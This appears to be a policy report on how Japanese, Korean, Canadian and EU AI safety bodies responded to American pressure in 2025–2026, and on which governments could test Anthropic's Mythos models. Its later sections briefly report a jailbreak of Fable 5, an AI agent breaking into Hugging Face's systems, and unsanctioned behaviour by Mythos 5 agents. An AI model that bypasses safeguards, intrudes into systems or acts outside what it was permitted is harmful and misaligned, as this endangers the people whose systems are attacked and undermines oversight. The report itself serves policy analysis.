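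The three partners said that foreign AI might spread through Japan without enough safety checks there, and that a foreign company might suddenly change or withdraw a service. Both risks give Japan reason to hedge, though its language toward Washington was much friendlier than Canada's.

### South Korea gives its institute a legal footing

South Korea opened its institute by reassuring business. In November 2024, The Asia Business Daily's *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active International Cooperation"* summarized Kim's message in its headline as "We Are Not a Regulatory Agency." He gathered 24 domestic companies and research bodies into a consortium and said they would share solutions so that safety rules did not hold companies back. The newspaper also reported that the institute was short of staff for international cooperation because it was an affiliate of the state laboratory ETRI.

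Parliament passed the AI Basic Act the next month, during the political crisis that followed President Yoon Suk Yeol's declaration of martial law. *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the date of enactment as 21 January 2025, one day after Trump's inauguration. South Korea had therefore settled the main points of its law before it could react to his policy.

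South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It covers industry promotion, safety and transparency, and it requires foreign AI companies operating in the country to name a local representative. The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* explains that the science minister is to "establish, designate, or operate" an institute that studies AI safety risks and cooperates with others on them. This wording seems to let the minister keep the institute inside ETRI or arrange it differently.

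The statute does make the institute harder to rename. Article 12 of the amended Act has the heading "AI Safety Institute" in the English version published by the Korea Legislation Research Institute (KLRI, 2026). Kyle renamed Britain's institute in a speech, but if a South Korean minister did the same, the new name would conflict with the law until parliament amended it.

MLex's *South Korea AI Basic Act amendment approved* reports that parliament approved the first amendment of the Act in December 2025, reorganising the National AI Committee, a presidential body, as the Presidential Council on National Artificial Intelligence Strategy. Lee's government could have used the amendment to change the article on the safety institute, but kept the article. Lee was eager to promote AI, and his changes affected the strategy council far more than the safety institute.

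The Stimson Center considered the government's 2025 preparations for the Act insufficient, although the institute was already running. Chung (2026), in *APAA e-Newsletter*, notes that the Act came with a one-year grace period, which ran past the end of 2026. The delay benefited domestic companies as well as American ones, so it is poor evidence that Seoul was giving way to Washington.

The US International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* advised American companies to check whether they complied with the Act before launching products in Korea. The agency was helping companies follow the rules even though it belongs to the Commerce Department, whose secretary had told the US centre to guard against burdensome foreign regulation.

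The Korea AI Safety Institute now works on security as well as safety. Its *Organization* page lists "Response to AI risks in national security" alongside evaluation, safety frameworks, basic research and work with other institutes. In October 2026 it held its first joint technical workshop with the Japanese institute. Thirty people attended over two days, and the Korean side presented its work on policy, model evaluation and attacks that combine text with other kinds of input (春夏冬, 2026, *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合 2日間で30人、韓国側はマルチモーダル・レッドチーミングを紹介*).

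### Who asked the Network to drop "safety"

*Global AI safety group rebranding reflects changing focus, South Korea says* (Yoo, 2025) reports that the head of South Korea's institute explained the Network's December 2025 name change as a way to realign priorities amid rapid advances in AI. The members had agreed to the new name after Britain led calls to move away from the old one.

This weakens the idea that Washington demanded the change, though Britain may have proposed it to keep the Americans comfortable. In the same interview, the South Korean director said his agency was preparing a "national AI safety ecosystem master plan". He could accept a neutral title for an international group and still use "safety" at home, where he needed the word for a law about to take effect.

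### Agreements with American developers

South Korea moved from general partnerships with American companies to safety agreements within nine months. In October 2025 the science ministry signed a memorandum with OpenAI on developing the AI industry, using AI in public services and training people. The Korea Herald's *S. Korea in early talks with Anthropic on AI cooperation* (2026) describes a February 2026 meeting between the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. A month later, officials said they still had not decided anything.

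On 3 June South Korea's science ministry confirmed that the state internet security agency, KISA, would have access to Anthropic's Mythos model, according to The Straits Times' *South Korea secures access to Anthropic's Mythos AI model, Science Ministry says*. The access went to this cyber defence agency, not to the safety institute. On 17 June the ministry announced a security partnership with OpenAI, which IANS's *S. Korea 4th country to forge AI security alliance with OpenAI* (2026) describes as the company's fourth with a country.

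The agreement with Anthropic came a day later and followed earlier cooperation with OpenAI and Google DeepMind (김, 2026, *정부, 앤트로픽과 'AI 안전' 협력 체결…글로벌 AI 동맹 확대*). According to Asia Today's *“글로벌 AI 안전 동맹 추진”…앤트로픽과 ‘맞손’ 잡은 과기부* (2026), the institute and Anthropic would work together on evaluating models and autonomous agents. They would examine safety and misuse in Korean, and use simulated attacks to find weaknesses in agents. They would also quickly share information on software vulnerabilities, including in finance.

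Anthropic had commercial reasons to agree. It opened an office in Seoul that week (Nam, 2026, *Anthropic opens Seoul office to expand ties with Korean AI ecosystem*), and Korea ranked seventh of 116 countries for use of Claude relative to its working-age population. An Anthropic executive called Korea one of the company's most important markets in the region. Seoul's influence with the developers came at least as much from their Korean customers as from its diplomacy with Washington.

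Asia Today's account of the South Korean agreement does not mention testing models before release. Japan's October 2025 memorandum with Anthropic was about exchanging methods, and Canada has no comparable agreement with an American developer. The lack of guaranteed access became apparent in September 2026, when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* quotes the director of the UK institute as writing that Anthropic had made clear that "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model". The Japanese and South Korean agreements, whatever their value for research, did not secure access to it.

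### Home politics and Washington

Japan and South Korea kept "safety" in the names of their institutes, and dropping the word was evidently not a condition of cooperation with the United States. Washington signed technology agreements with both countries in October 2025 that included passages on the institutes, and American developers later signed safety agreements with them. Canada is a weaker test of this, because its dispute with Washington was about trade and sovereignty and would probably have happened whatever it called its institute.

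The institutes' work changed more than their names. Japan planned the largest shift, from writing guides and tools toward evaluating advanced models with a much bigger staff. South Korea's institute gained a legal basis and industry partners, but its main tasks stayed broadly the same. Canada kept its research programme and added evaluation and cyber defence. In December 2026, much of the new work in all three countries was still only planned or recently agreed.

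Domestic politics explains these choices better than American pressure. South Korea passed its law before Trump took office. Japan enlarged its institute to support AI adoption under light regulation. Canada began emphasizing safety again when its public distrusted AI and a shooting had raised questions about ChatGPT. If the three governments had mainly been following the United States, at least one would probably have dropped "safety" from its institute's name after the US did so in June 2025.

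The evidence that American policy influenced these governments is strongest for 2025. Solomon's early emphasis on growth matched American priorities, and all three governments accepted the Network's neutral new name. But Champagne had linked safety to productivity in 2024, and Kim had promised not to regulate and Japan had preferred guidelines before Vance's speech in Paris. American policy therefore reinforced positions these governments already held.

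Washington had more influence on where the three countries looked for partners. Canada turned toward Germany, Britain and the EU because it wanted to depend less on the United States, and ISED said so in nearly those words. Japan and South Korea kept their agreements with Washington and added direct ties to American companies. The abilities of AI models also pushed governments toward security at the same time. Mythos made software security urgent in Japan and South Korea, and an AI-enabled attack made it urgent in Canada, so the growing attention to security in 2026 is weak evidence that any of them was copying the United States.

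## The EU AI Office under American pressure, 2025 to 2026

The AI Act sets the EU AI Office's main task, so changing that task requires a Commission proposal and the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states. This protected the office from sudden decisions like the one that renamed the British institute, but the law also made the office an obvious target for the US campaign against foreign rules.

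### What developers must do

Under the AI Act, all developers that put a general-purpose model on the EU market must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. They must also give information to the companies that build products on their models.

Developers of the most advanced models, which the Act calls models with "systemic risk", must also notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, report serious incidents and protect their models against cyberattack. Under the European Commission's *Recital 114*, they must evaluate the models, particularly before first putting them on the market, and document adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Developers can do this themselves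 or use outsiders, so government testers have no routine part in it.

EU law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 calculations. The European Commission can change this threshold, and can designate other models based on their abilities, number of users or the tools they can operate.

These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Developers of models already on sale before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. An open licence does not exempt a model with systemic risk, as the Arabic-language news site Arab48 notes in *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

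### The Code of Practice

On 10 July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice, in which independent experts spelled out how developers could meet these duties. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to developers of models with systemic risk.

A company that signs the safety chapter agrees to write a framework for finding and limiting severe risks, and to decide in advance how much risk it will accept. The framework must cover four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Before release, the company sends the AI Office a report on the model, its evaluations and its safeguards. In most cases it must also let independent evaluators test the model. After release, it monitors the model and reports serious incidents,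 within two days if the model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

The list of dangers resembles the British institute's research programme more than the US centre's priorities, from which Lutnick had left out loss of control and manipulation.

American developers still signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories, along with France's Mistral AI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which suggests that it objected more to the copyright and transparency provisions than to testing. Meta did not sign, but it must still comply with the AI Act.

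Signing the Code brings a modest legal benefit, because the Commission must take commitments under it into account when setting a fine. But *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) says that such codes have "limited legal effect" and do not create a presumption that a company is complying.

### How the Commission can demand access to a model

The AI Office prefers to begin informally. In the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, officials describe technical discussions with developers as their "first tool of choice" and keep formal powers for cases where talking is not enough. The formal route then runs as follows:

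1. **Information.** Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, the Commission asks the developer for documents or other information. It must give the legal basis and purpose, specify what it wants, set a deadline and warn of the fines for false or incomplete answers.
2. **Grounds for an evaluation.** Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office may evaluate the model if the information is insufficient to judge whether the developer is complying, or if it wants to investigate systemic risks across the EU. A warning from the Act's scientific panel is the main example of what might prompt an investigation of systemic risk. The office must consult the AI Board, where the member states sit.
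3. **The demand for access.** The Commission states its legal basis, purpose and reasons, sets a deadline and names the fines for refusing.
4. **Testing.** The office's staff or independent experts evaluate the model.
5. **Consequences.** Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission can request safety measures if the evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. It can also request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

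An inadequate written answer from a developer can therefore be enough for the Commission to demand access to its model. The Commission does not first have to show that the model is dangerous or that the developer broke the law, but the access it requests must be appropriate to the purpose of the evaluation.

That access can go much deeper than what the British institute usually gets. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), it can include the model's source code, its weights, the computers that run it and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The European Commission can also make the developer switch off logging that would record the testers' work, which helps keep the test prompts secret from the developer.

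Outside experts must be independent of developers. The Commission checks for shared ownership, staff or resources, and for contracts with any developer over at least the previous 12 months. The requirement makes the results more credible but may exclude some of the best evaluators, since much of their work comes from the companies whose models they test.

Under Article 101 of the EU's AI Act, a developer that refuses access, deliberately or through negligence, risks a fine of up to €15 million, or up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover if that turnover exceeds €500 million. Before imposing a fine, the European Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

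In urgent cases, if the Commission finds an apparent breach and a risk of serious damage, for instance to health, it can order interim measures before opening proceedings, including keeping a model off the market.

Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* ranks the Office's powers among the most far-reaching that any government has claimed over frontier AI. That is right on paper, and no other allied institute has comparable powers. But the procedure for using them is a poor substitute for early access to models. Consulting the Board, drafting a decision and waiting out a deadline could use up the few weeks in which a voluntary tester examines a model before release. A developer can also keep a model out of the EU, or release it to a few chosen partners elsewhere. When Anthropic left the EU out of its limited release of Mythos in April 2026, the Commission's powers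 were still four months from taking effect, and they probably would not have covered a model that was not offered in Europe.

### The American campaign against EU digital rules

The Trump administration openly objected to European digital rules. In a memorandum of 21 February 2025, ten days after Vance's speech in Paris, Trump threatened tariffs in response to foreign taxes and fines on American technology companies.

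After trade talks, Brussels and Washington issued a joint statement on 21 August 2025 in which they agreed to address unjustified barriers to digital trade. The EU also confirmed that it would not introduce network usage fees, which American platforms had opposed. The statement did not mention the AI Act. It left each side to decide which barriers were unjustified, so Washington could later cite it against the Act and Brussels could reply that it had made no commitment on AI.

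The dispute escalated just before the AI Office gained its powers. In July 2026 the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms. Soares reports that Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price".

These texts all concern digital rules in general. Washington came closest to challenging the rules for AI models directly in April 2025, when, according to press reports, the US mission to the EU wrote to the Commission to oppose the draft Code of Practice. The Commission published the Code less than three months later.

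### What the Omnibus changed

The EU weakened part of the AI Act. On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of amendments, the *Digital Omnibus on AI*. Parliament and the member states reached a provisional deal in May 2026, and the amendments took effect on 27 July, six days before many of the rules they postponed were due to apply.

| Rule | Original date | After the Omnibus |
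|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | No specific ban | 2 December 2026 |
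| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission powers to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

The high-risk rules apply to systems based on their use, such as choosing between job applicants, and bind the companies that build or use them. Postponing these rules did not release any developer from the duty to assess whether its model could help with a cyberattack. Lawmakers also left unchanged the articles on requesting information, demanding access, ordering measures and fining model developers.

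In the Digital Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council enlarged the AI Office's role in one respect. The office became solely responsible for supervising AI products built on a general-purpose model when the same corporate group makes both. Previously, the same company had to make both. The office also took charge of AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. Many of the companies affected are American, so the Omnibus moved part of their supervision to Brussels while giving smaller firms relief.

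The new ban also concerned an American company's product. In January 2026 the Commission had opened an investigation into Musk's platform X under another law, the Digital Services Act, after manipulated sexual images made with its Grok tool appeared there, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Lawmakers seeking mainly to placate Washington would have had reason to avoid the subject.

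### Washington or European industry

The official explanation for the delay is practical. European bodies were late in writing technical standards for high-risk systems, and member states were late in appointing the authorities that would supervise those systems. Companies would have had to comply without knowing exactly what was required. The European Commission also cited problems that businesses and others had raised in consultations during 2025.

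In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral AI, asked the Commission in an open letter for a two-year pause on the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems and general-purpose models. European complaints about regulation predated Trump's second term. In September 2024 Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister, warned in a report for the Commission that the EU's digital rules were holding back its technology companies.

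The specific changes in the Omnibus also serve European factories and start-ups much more than the American companies whose treatment Washington complained about. Lawmakers moved machinery from the Act's main high-risk regime to the EU's machinery law, a change that mainly helps manufacturers. They also extended privileges for small firms to slightly larger ones and softened a duty to train staff in using AI.

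The EU kept the rules for general-purpose models on schedule, even though they fall mostly on American developers and European industry also wanted them suspended. If American pressure had been decisive, these would have been the obvious rules to delay. American companies gained some time from the Omnibus, because they too sell high-risk systems and must mark AI-generated content. The trade dispute may also have made delay more attractive to governments already inclined toward it. But lobbying within Europe and the missing standards explain the timing and content of the Omnibus well enough without American pressure.

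American pressure may affect enforcement more than the text of the law. The Commission decides case by case whether to demand access or impose a fine, so it can hold back without amending the law. Researchers and campaign groups saw this risk in July 2026, when they sent a letter urging von der Leyen and Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, to use the new powers "with confidence and resolve". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the letter, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years.

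### From trustworthy to simple

European officials also changed their vocabulary, adding new terms while keeping the old ones. The AI Act's stated purpose was to promote "human-centric and trustworthy" AI. The Commission called its 2025 proposal a "simplification" of how the rules worked. In the final text, lawmakers described the compliance burden as "heavier than expected" and justified new standards for industry as a way to "enhance competitiveness and innovation".

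The first recital of the same document repeats the older aim of trustworthy AI, and lawmakers insisted that simpler rules would not reduce protection. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* likewise describes the May 2026 deal as making compliance easier while keeping the Act's main provisions. When enforcement began in August, Virkkunen praised a framework for "trustworthy AI" that also gives innovators "legal certainty", according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*.

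This was a milder change than Britain's, where the government removed "Safety" from the institute's name and narrowed its remit. The EU AI Office still has an AI safety team, and the Commission still counts loss of control and threats to fundamental rights among the risks that developers of the most advanced models must address. The new emphasis also sounds closer to the arguments of European businesses than to Vance's. The Omnibus was meant to make compliance easier for everyone, with the most relief for smaller European firms.

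### The first requests

Sorbonne University's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, which summarises Commission guidance, says officials expected developers to work informally with the AI Office's technical staff during the year before the office's powers began. But developers of the most advanced models were already legally required to notify the office.

In July 2026, days before enforcement of the EU's rules on AI models started, an AI agent running on two OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models. Europe's Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology firms, complained that the EU had said nothing about the first such intrusion. The Commission could not yet fine anyone under the rules, but it could have commented.

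It sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets:

- One concerned safety and security, including outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, but Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models.
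- The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training content and had not joined the informal talks. They had to explain how they complied with EU copyright rules and supply the missing summaries.

Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, but Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August. The earlier date is more likely, because Mätzler advises developers who deal with the office and 29 August was a Saturday. Mondaq connects the figure of more than 30 companies with copyright, while Arab48 connects it with safety measures. Arab48 adds that some of the companies were Chinese.

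Mätzler also reports that the office titled the document "Simple request for information", which could mislead a recipient. A company can decline to answer a simple request from the office about an AI product, but the Act requires model developers to supply the information and lets the Commission fine them if they do not.

The Commission was still reviewing the replies in October. The requests were the first step in the formal process and did not imply that any company had broken the law. A request for information does not give the office a model to test, but asking about outside evaluations was a sensible place to start because a small office can learn a lot by checking how well others have tested a model.

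### How much the office can test

The AI Office had 145 staff in six teams in July 2026, according to a Commission official quoted by Soares. The AI safety team had 38 and the regulation and compliance team 34. Touzet estimated that only about 35 people worked on enforcement and wanted them to concentrate on the few developers with the most capable models. The British institute had around 200 people.

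Even 38 overstates the office's testing capacity, because the safety team also has to read developers' frameworks and reports, talk to them and follow up incidents. The Commission has tried to fill the gap with outside experts. It announced in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) that Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, would advise on model testing and evaluation. A scientific panel of 60 independent experts had just held its first meeting. The Commission can save time by appointing panel members directly as evaluators, but they are advisers, not a standing laboratory.

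Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that the Commission expected about 40 additional posts in the two enforcement units during 2027, subject to that year's EU budget. In the Omnibus, lawmakers had called for enough permanent staff with deep technical expertise, but the Commission was advertising contract posts.

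## Who could test Claude Mythos, April to July 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model it considered too dangerous for general sale, and several allied governments wanted to examine it at the same time. What each received is the closest thing to a natural experiment on whether staying close to Washington brought access to American models. Britain had matched much of the Trump administration's wording, while the EU was four months from being able to enforce its rules against American developers. The comparison is imperfect because the UK institute also had far more testing experience than the EU AI Office, and Anthropic was in a dispute with the administration throughout.

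### Why Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview

Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview because of its skill at hacking. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities, nearly all without human guidance, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in an operating system often used to run firewalls, had gone unnoticed for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine remotely. A criminal with the same model could break into systems before their owners knew anything was wrong.

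On 7 April Anthropic launched Project Glasswing to give defenders access to Mythos Preview first. Eleven partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, could use the model to find and repair flaws in important software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic did not plan to release the model generally. It first wanted to develop safeguards against the most dangerous requests and test them on a less capable model.

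Glasswing suited companies such as banks, which wanted the model to repair their own systems, better than safety institutes, which wanted to find out what it could do and how its safeguards failed so that they could advise ministers. No government body was among the launch partners, although Anthropic was already discussing the model with US officials. The announcement did not explain how a foreign government could apply.

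### Britain inside, the EU outside

The UK institute got access to Mythos almost immediately. According to Dubois and Murgia (2026), in the Financial Times report *Anthropic offers EU access to Mythos*, the institute evaluated the model before the rollout. Volpicelli (2026), in the Bloomberg report *Anthropic to give EU’s cybersecurity agency access to Mythos*, says it did so shortly afterwards. The institute published its assessment on 13 April, six days after the announcement. It found that Mythos was significantly better at hacking than earlier models, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended systems.

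Officials elsewhere in Europe knew much less. POLITICO asked eight national cybersecurity agencies about Mythos, and only Germany's, the BSI, confirmed that it was talking to Anthropic. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*, which relays the findings, reports that the BSI had learned something from the talks about how the model worked but had not been able to test it. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, declined to say whether it was in contact with the company. The EU AI Office was in regular contact with Anthropic under the Code of Practice but did not answer when POLITICO asked whether it had access to Mythos.

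By 11 May, the European Commission had met Anthropic four or five times without getting Mythos, according to Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier (Schaefer 2026, *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*). The AI Act was little help because Anthropic had not put Mythos on the European market, as Laura Caroli, who helped draft the Act, told POLITICO. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that Regnier promised the AI Office would obtain access "if needed" once its powers began in August.

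There are two competing explanations for the difference between Britain and the EU. Harry Law, a researcher at Cambridge, thought Anthropic might be choosing the best outside testers while minimizing leaks and bureaucracy. He told Schaefer that the UK institute had a proven record and that the AI Office was "an unknown quantity". The Decoder similarly attributes the difference to Europe's lack of a technical counterpart to the British institute, which had more than 100 technical staff and could pay above standard government rates. If this is right, Britain owed its access to work it had mostly done before Trump returned to office.

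The other explanation is political. Schaefer reports that Washington opposed any expansion of access to Mythos on security grounds. Britain kept its access, perhaps because its institute already had the model or because American officials trusted Britain more. Stéphanie Yon-Courtin, a French member of the European Parliament, said that if Washington was limiting the EU's access, this raised "a fundamental issue for Europe's digital sovereignty". The evidence from April and May does not show which explanation is right, since under either one Britain would get the model and the EU would not.

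The AI Office's inexperience and coming enforcement powers did not put off every American developer. In May OpenAI offered its own cyber model, which Schaefer calls ChatGPT 5.5-Cyber, to the AI Office and to European businesses and governments, along with security briefings from its engineers. But OpenAI also had a commercial interest in appearing generous while its rival was refusing. George Osborne, the former British chancellor who runs the company's work with governments, said that AI companies should not be the "sole arbiters of cyber safety".

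### The offer to ENISA

Commission officials flew to San Francisco on 28 May to ask for access to Mythos. Anthropic gave its answer that weekend, and on 1 June Volpicelli reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that ENISA would join Project Glasswing. An ENISA spokesperson confirmed the offer to Dubois and Murgia but said the two sides were still negotiating conditions. One open question was how much access Anthropic would gain to the EU's systems while ENISA used the model on them.

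The offer therefore did not amount to access. A source at ENISA told the news agency Agence Europe that it "has not yet been confirmed" (Pisonero Hernández, *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*). Regnier credited the offer to the Commission's "strong bilateral co-operation" with the company. That is plausible, since the offer followed weeks of requests and a visit, and Anthropic made it while Washington reportedly still objected to wider sharing.

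Anthropic chose a cyber defence agency rather than the AI Office. South Korea's access, confirmed two days later, likewise went to its internet security agency, KISA, rather than its safety institute. Until then, Dubois and Murgia wrote, the British government was the only body outside the United States known to have received the model. Britain's was still the only allied AI institute known to have access.

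### Security agencies take over testing in Washington

On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Having revoked Biden's AI order, he now asked developers for voluntary early access of his own. He gave the work to the Treasury and to two security bodies, the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign intelligence and protects military networks, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). They had 60 days to set up a process with these steps:

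1. The agencies assess the hacking ability of AI models in a classified benchmarking process.
2. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
3. Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners".
4. Developers and the government choose together which trusted partners then receive the model early.

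Trump expressly ruled out using this section of the order to create a mandatory licence for new models. *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), an analysis by the London think tank Chatham House, describes the 30 days as a period before general release, but the order puts them before any release to other trusted partners. The difference matters to a foreign institute because it could at best be a trusted partner under this framework, so it would get access after the US government, and its place would be partly an American decision. Trump did not mention allied governments or their institutes.

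He did not name the US centre either. The commerce secretary, acting through the director of NIST, was only one of several officials the lead agencies had to consult. A month earlier, the centre had seemed to be gaining influence. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported on 5 May that the centre had expanded its testing agreements with developers, and quoted its new director, Chris Fall, on the importance of independent measurement. Fall had taken over after the administration reportedly pushed out Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, four days after he started.

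On 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had told the US centre to pause its public reports on AI models while the administration carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the report. The centre would keep testing models and working with other agencies, but some people in the administration thought Trump had given a new group the work the centre was already doing. Neither the White House nor the centre responded to Gizmodo.

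Ted Budd, a Republican senator, responded to the report with a letter of protest to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios on 26 June (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He asked them to let the centre publish its research "to the extent possible". He supported the NSA's involvement and wanted the two bodies to work together. His best example was that the centre had warned American businesses about security weaknesses by publicly testing models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

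The allied institutes also had reason to worry, because their governments' technology agreements named the US centre as a partner, and the centre was apparently losing its public voice and its lead in testing the most important models. Britain and Canada share intelligence with the NSA and might learn some of its results that way, but such intelligence does not usually go to an AI institute in a civilian ministry. An ally that had adopted the language of "measurement" to suit the US centre had aligned itself with the weaker side of a dispute in Washington.

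### The directive of 12 June

Anthropic released two stronger models on 9 June. Claude Fable 5 was for general use, with safeguards against dangerous requests, and Mythos 5 was the same model with fewer restrictions, for approved users. In the weeks before the launch, the UK institute, the US government and private testers attacked Fable 5's safeguards to test them, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). At that point, the old arrangement was still working, and a British body could test an unreleased American model at the developer's invitation.

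Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordering it under export control powers to suspend access to both models for "any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States", including Anthropic's own foreign employees. US export rules can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, even in an office in California. The British law firm Mishcon de Reya explains in *Who pulls the plug* (2026) that Anthropic could not practically separate users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

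Lutnick's letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak for Fable 5, which essentially meant asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The company said the technique exposed only minor, known weaknesses, which other public models could also find. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted this done through a transparent process set by statute. Mishcon de Reya found Anthropic's defence awkward because the company had marketed the Mythos models as exceptionally dangerous and was now arguing that the jailbreak added little to what anyone could already do.

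A political dispute may also have contributed to the tighter control. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had demanded the use of Claude for all lawful purposes, and Anthropic had refused to allow its use for fully autonomous lethal weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, then labelled the company a "supply chain risk", a term normally reserved for foreign adversaries. Anthropic sued, and a federal judge found that the government's measures looked like punishment. But the dispute cannot fully explain the tighter control, because Chatham House notes that OpenAI also limited the release of its GPT-5.6 models in late June, reportedly at the government's request.

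For the allies, the important feature of Lutnick's directive was that nationality was its only test. It did not distinguish allies from adversaries, or allies that had signed a technology agreement from those that had not, so a British evaluator had the same standing as a Chinese one.

### Whether the UK institute lost access in June

The UK institute probably lost access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 12 June, though neither it nor Anthropic has publicly confirmed this. Its British staff were foreign nationals, and Anthropic announced no exemption for them and said it was removing access "for all users". The institute may have kept Mythos Preview, because Lutnick had not named it and Anthropic left it running for some organisations.

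Later events are consistent with a short interruption in the institute's access. It went on to publish findings about unsanctioned behaviour by agents running on Mythos 5, so it had that model at some point. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* describes a refusal in September as the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of testing before a release. A loss of access in June fits that account, because both models were already out when the directive arrived and the institute had done its work on Fable 5's safeguards. The interruption would have prevented follow-up testing, such as checking whether the disputed jailbreak worked, when an independent opinion would have been most useful.

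### How ENISA lost its place

In the week after the directive, Anthropic and ENISA held a previously arranged meeting and discussed whether the company could still provide the promised access. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency to meet Anthropic under a US export cloud* reports that the talks had shifted toward secure arrangements that would comply with the American order. On a Friday soon afterwards, probably 19 June, ENISA learned that it would not get the model.

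The directive's text does not fully explain this decision. Lutnick had named Mythos 5 and Fable 5, but Anthropic's offer dated from late May, when Mythos Preview was the only model in Glasswing. Cisco and the industrial security company Dragos, both American, told Bloomberg that they still had the preview, according to The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*. Anthropic did not say how it was choosing who could have access. It may have feared that giving a foreign agency a closely related model would provoke Washington, or American officials may have asked it not to. Either way, a European body that had been offered access fared worse than American companies that already had it.

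Brussels turned to the White House for access to American models. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) describes the change on 25 June: the EU had to negotiate with the US government, which could switch a model off, rather than with the company that made it. Leaders at the G7 summit in France that month also discussed a scheme that would give "trusted partners" access to the most advanced models. Chatham House warned that such a scheme would increase fears of a security gap between the countries inside it and everyone else. Unlike the directive, it would also reward governments for being on good terms with Washington.

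### The easing and the lifting

Lutnick relaxed the directive on 26 June. In a letter quoted in the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026), he wrote that enough safeguards were in place for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5. The partners were all American, and Engadget's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* cites a report that there were more than 100, including large companies and government agencies.

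He lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. The German broadcaster DW says he did so after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to detect and address security risks proactively. Fable 5 returned to users around the world the next day. Chatham House presumed that the EU would also regain access to Mythos.

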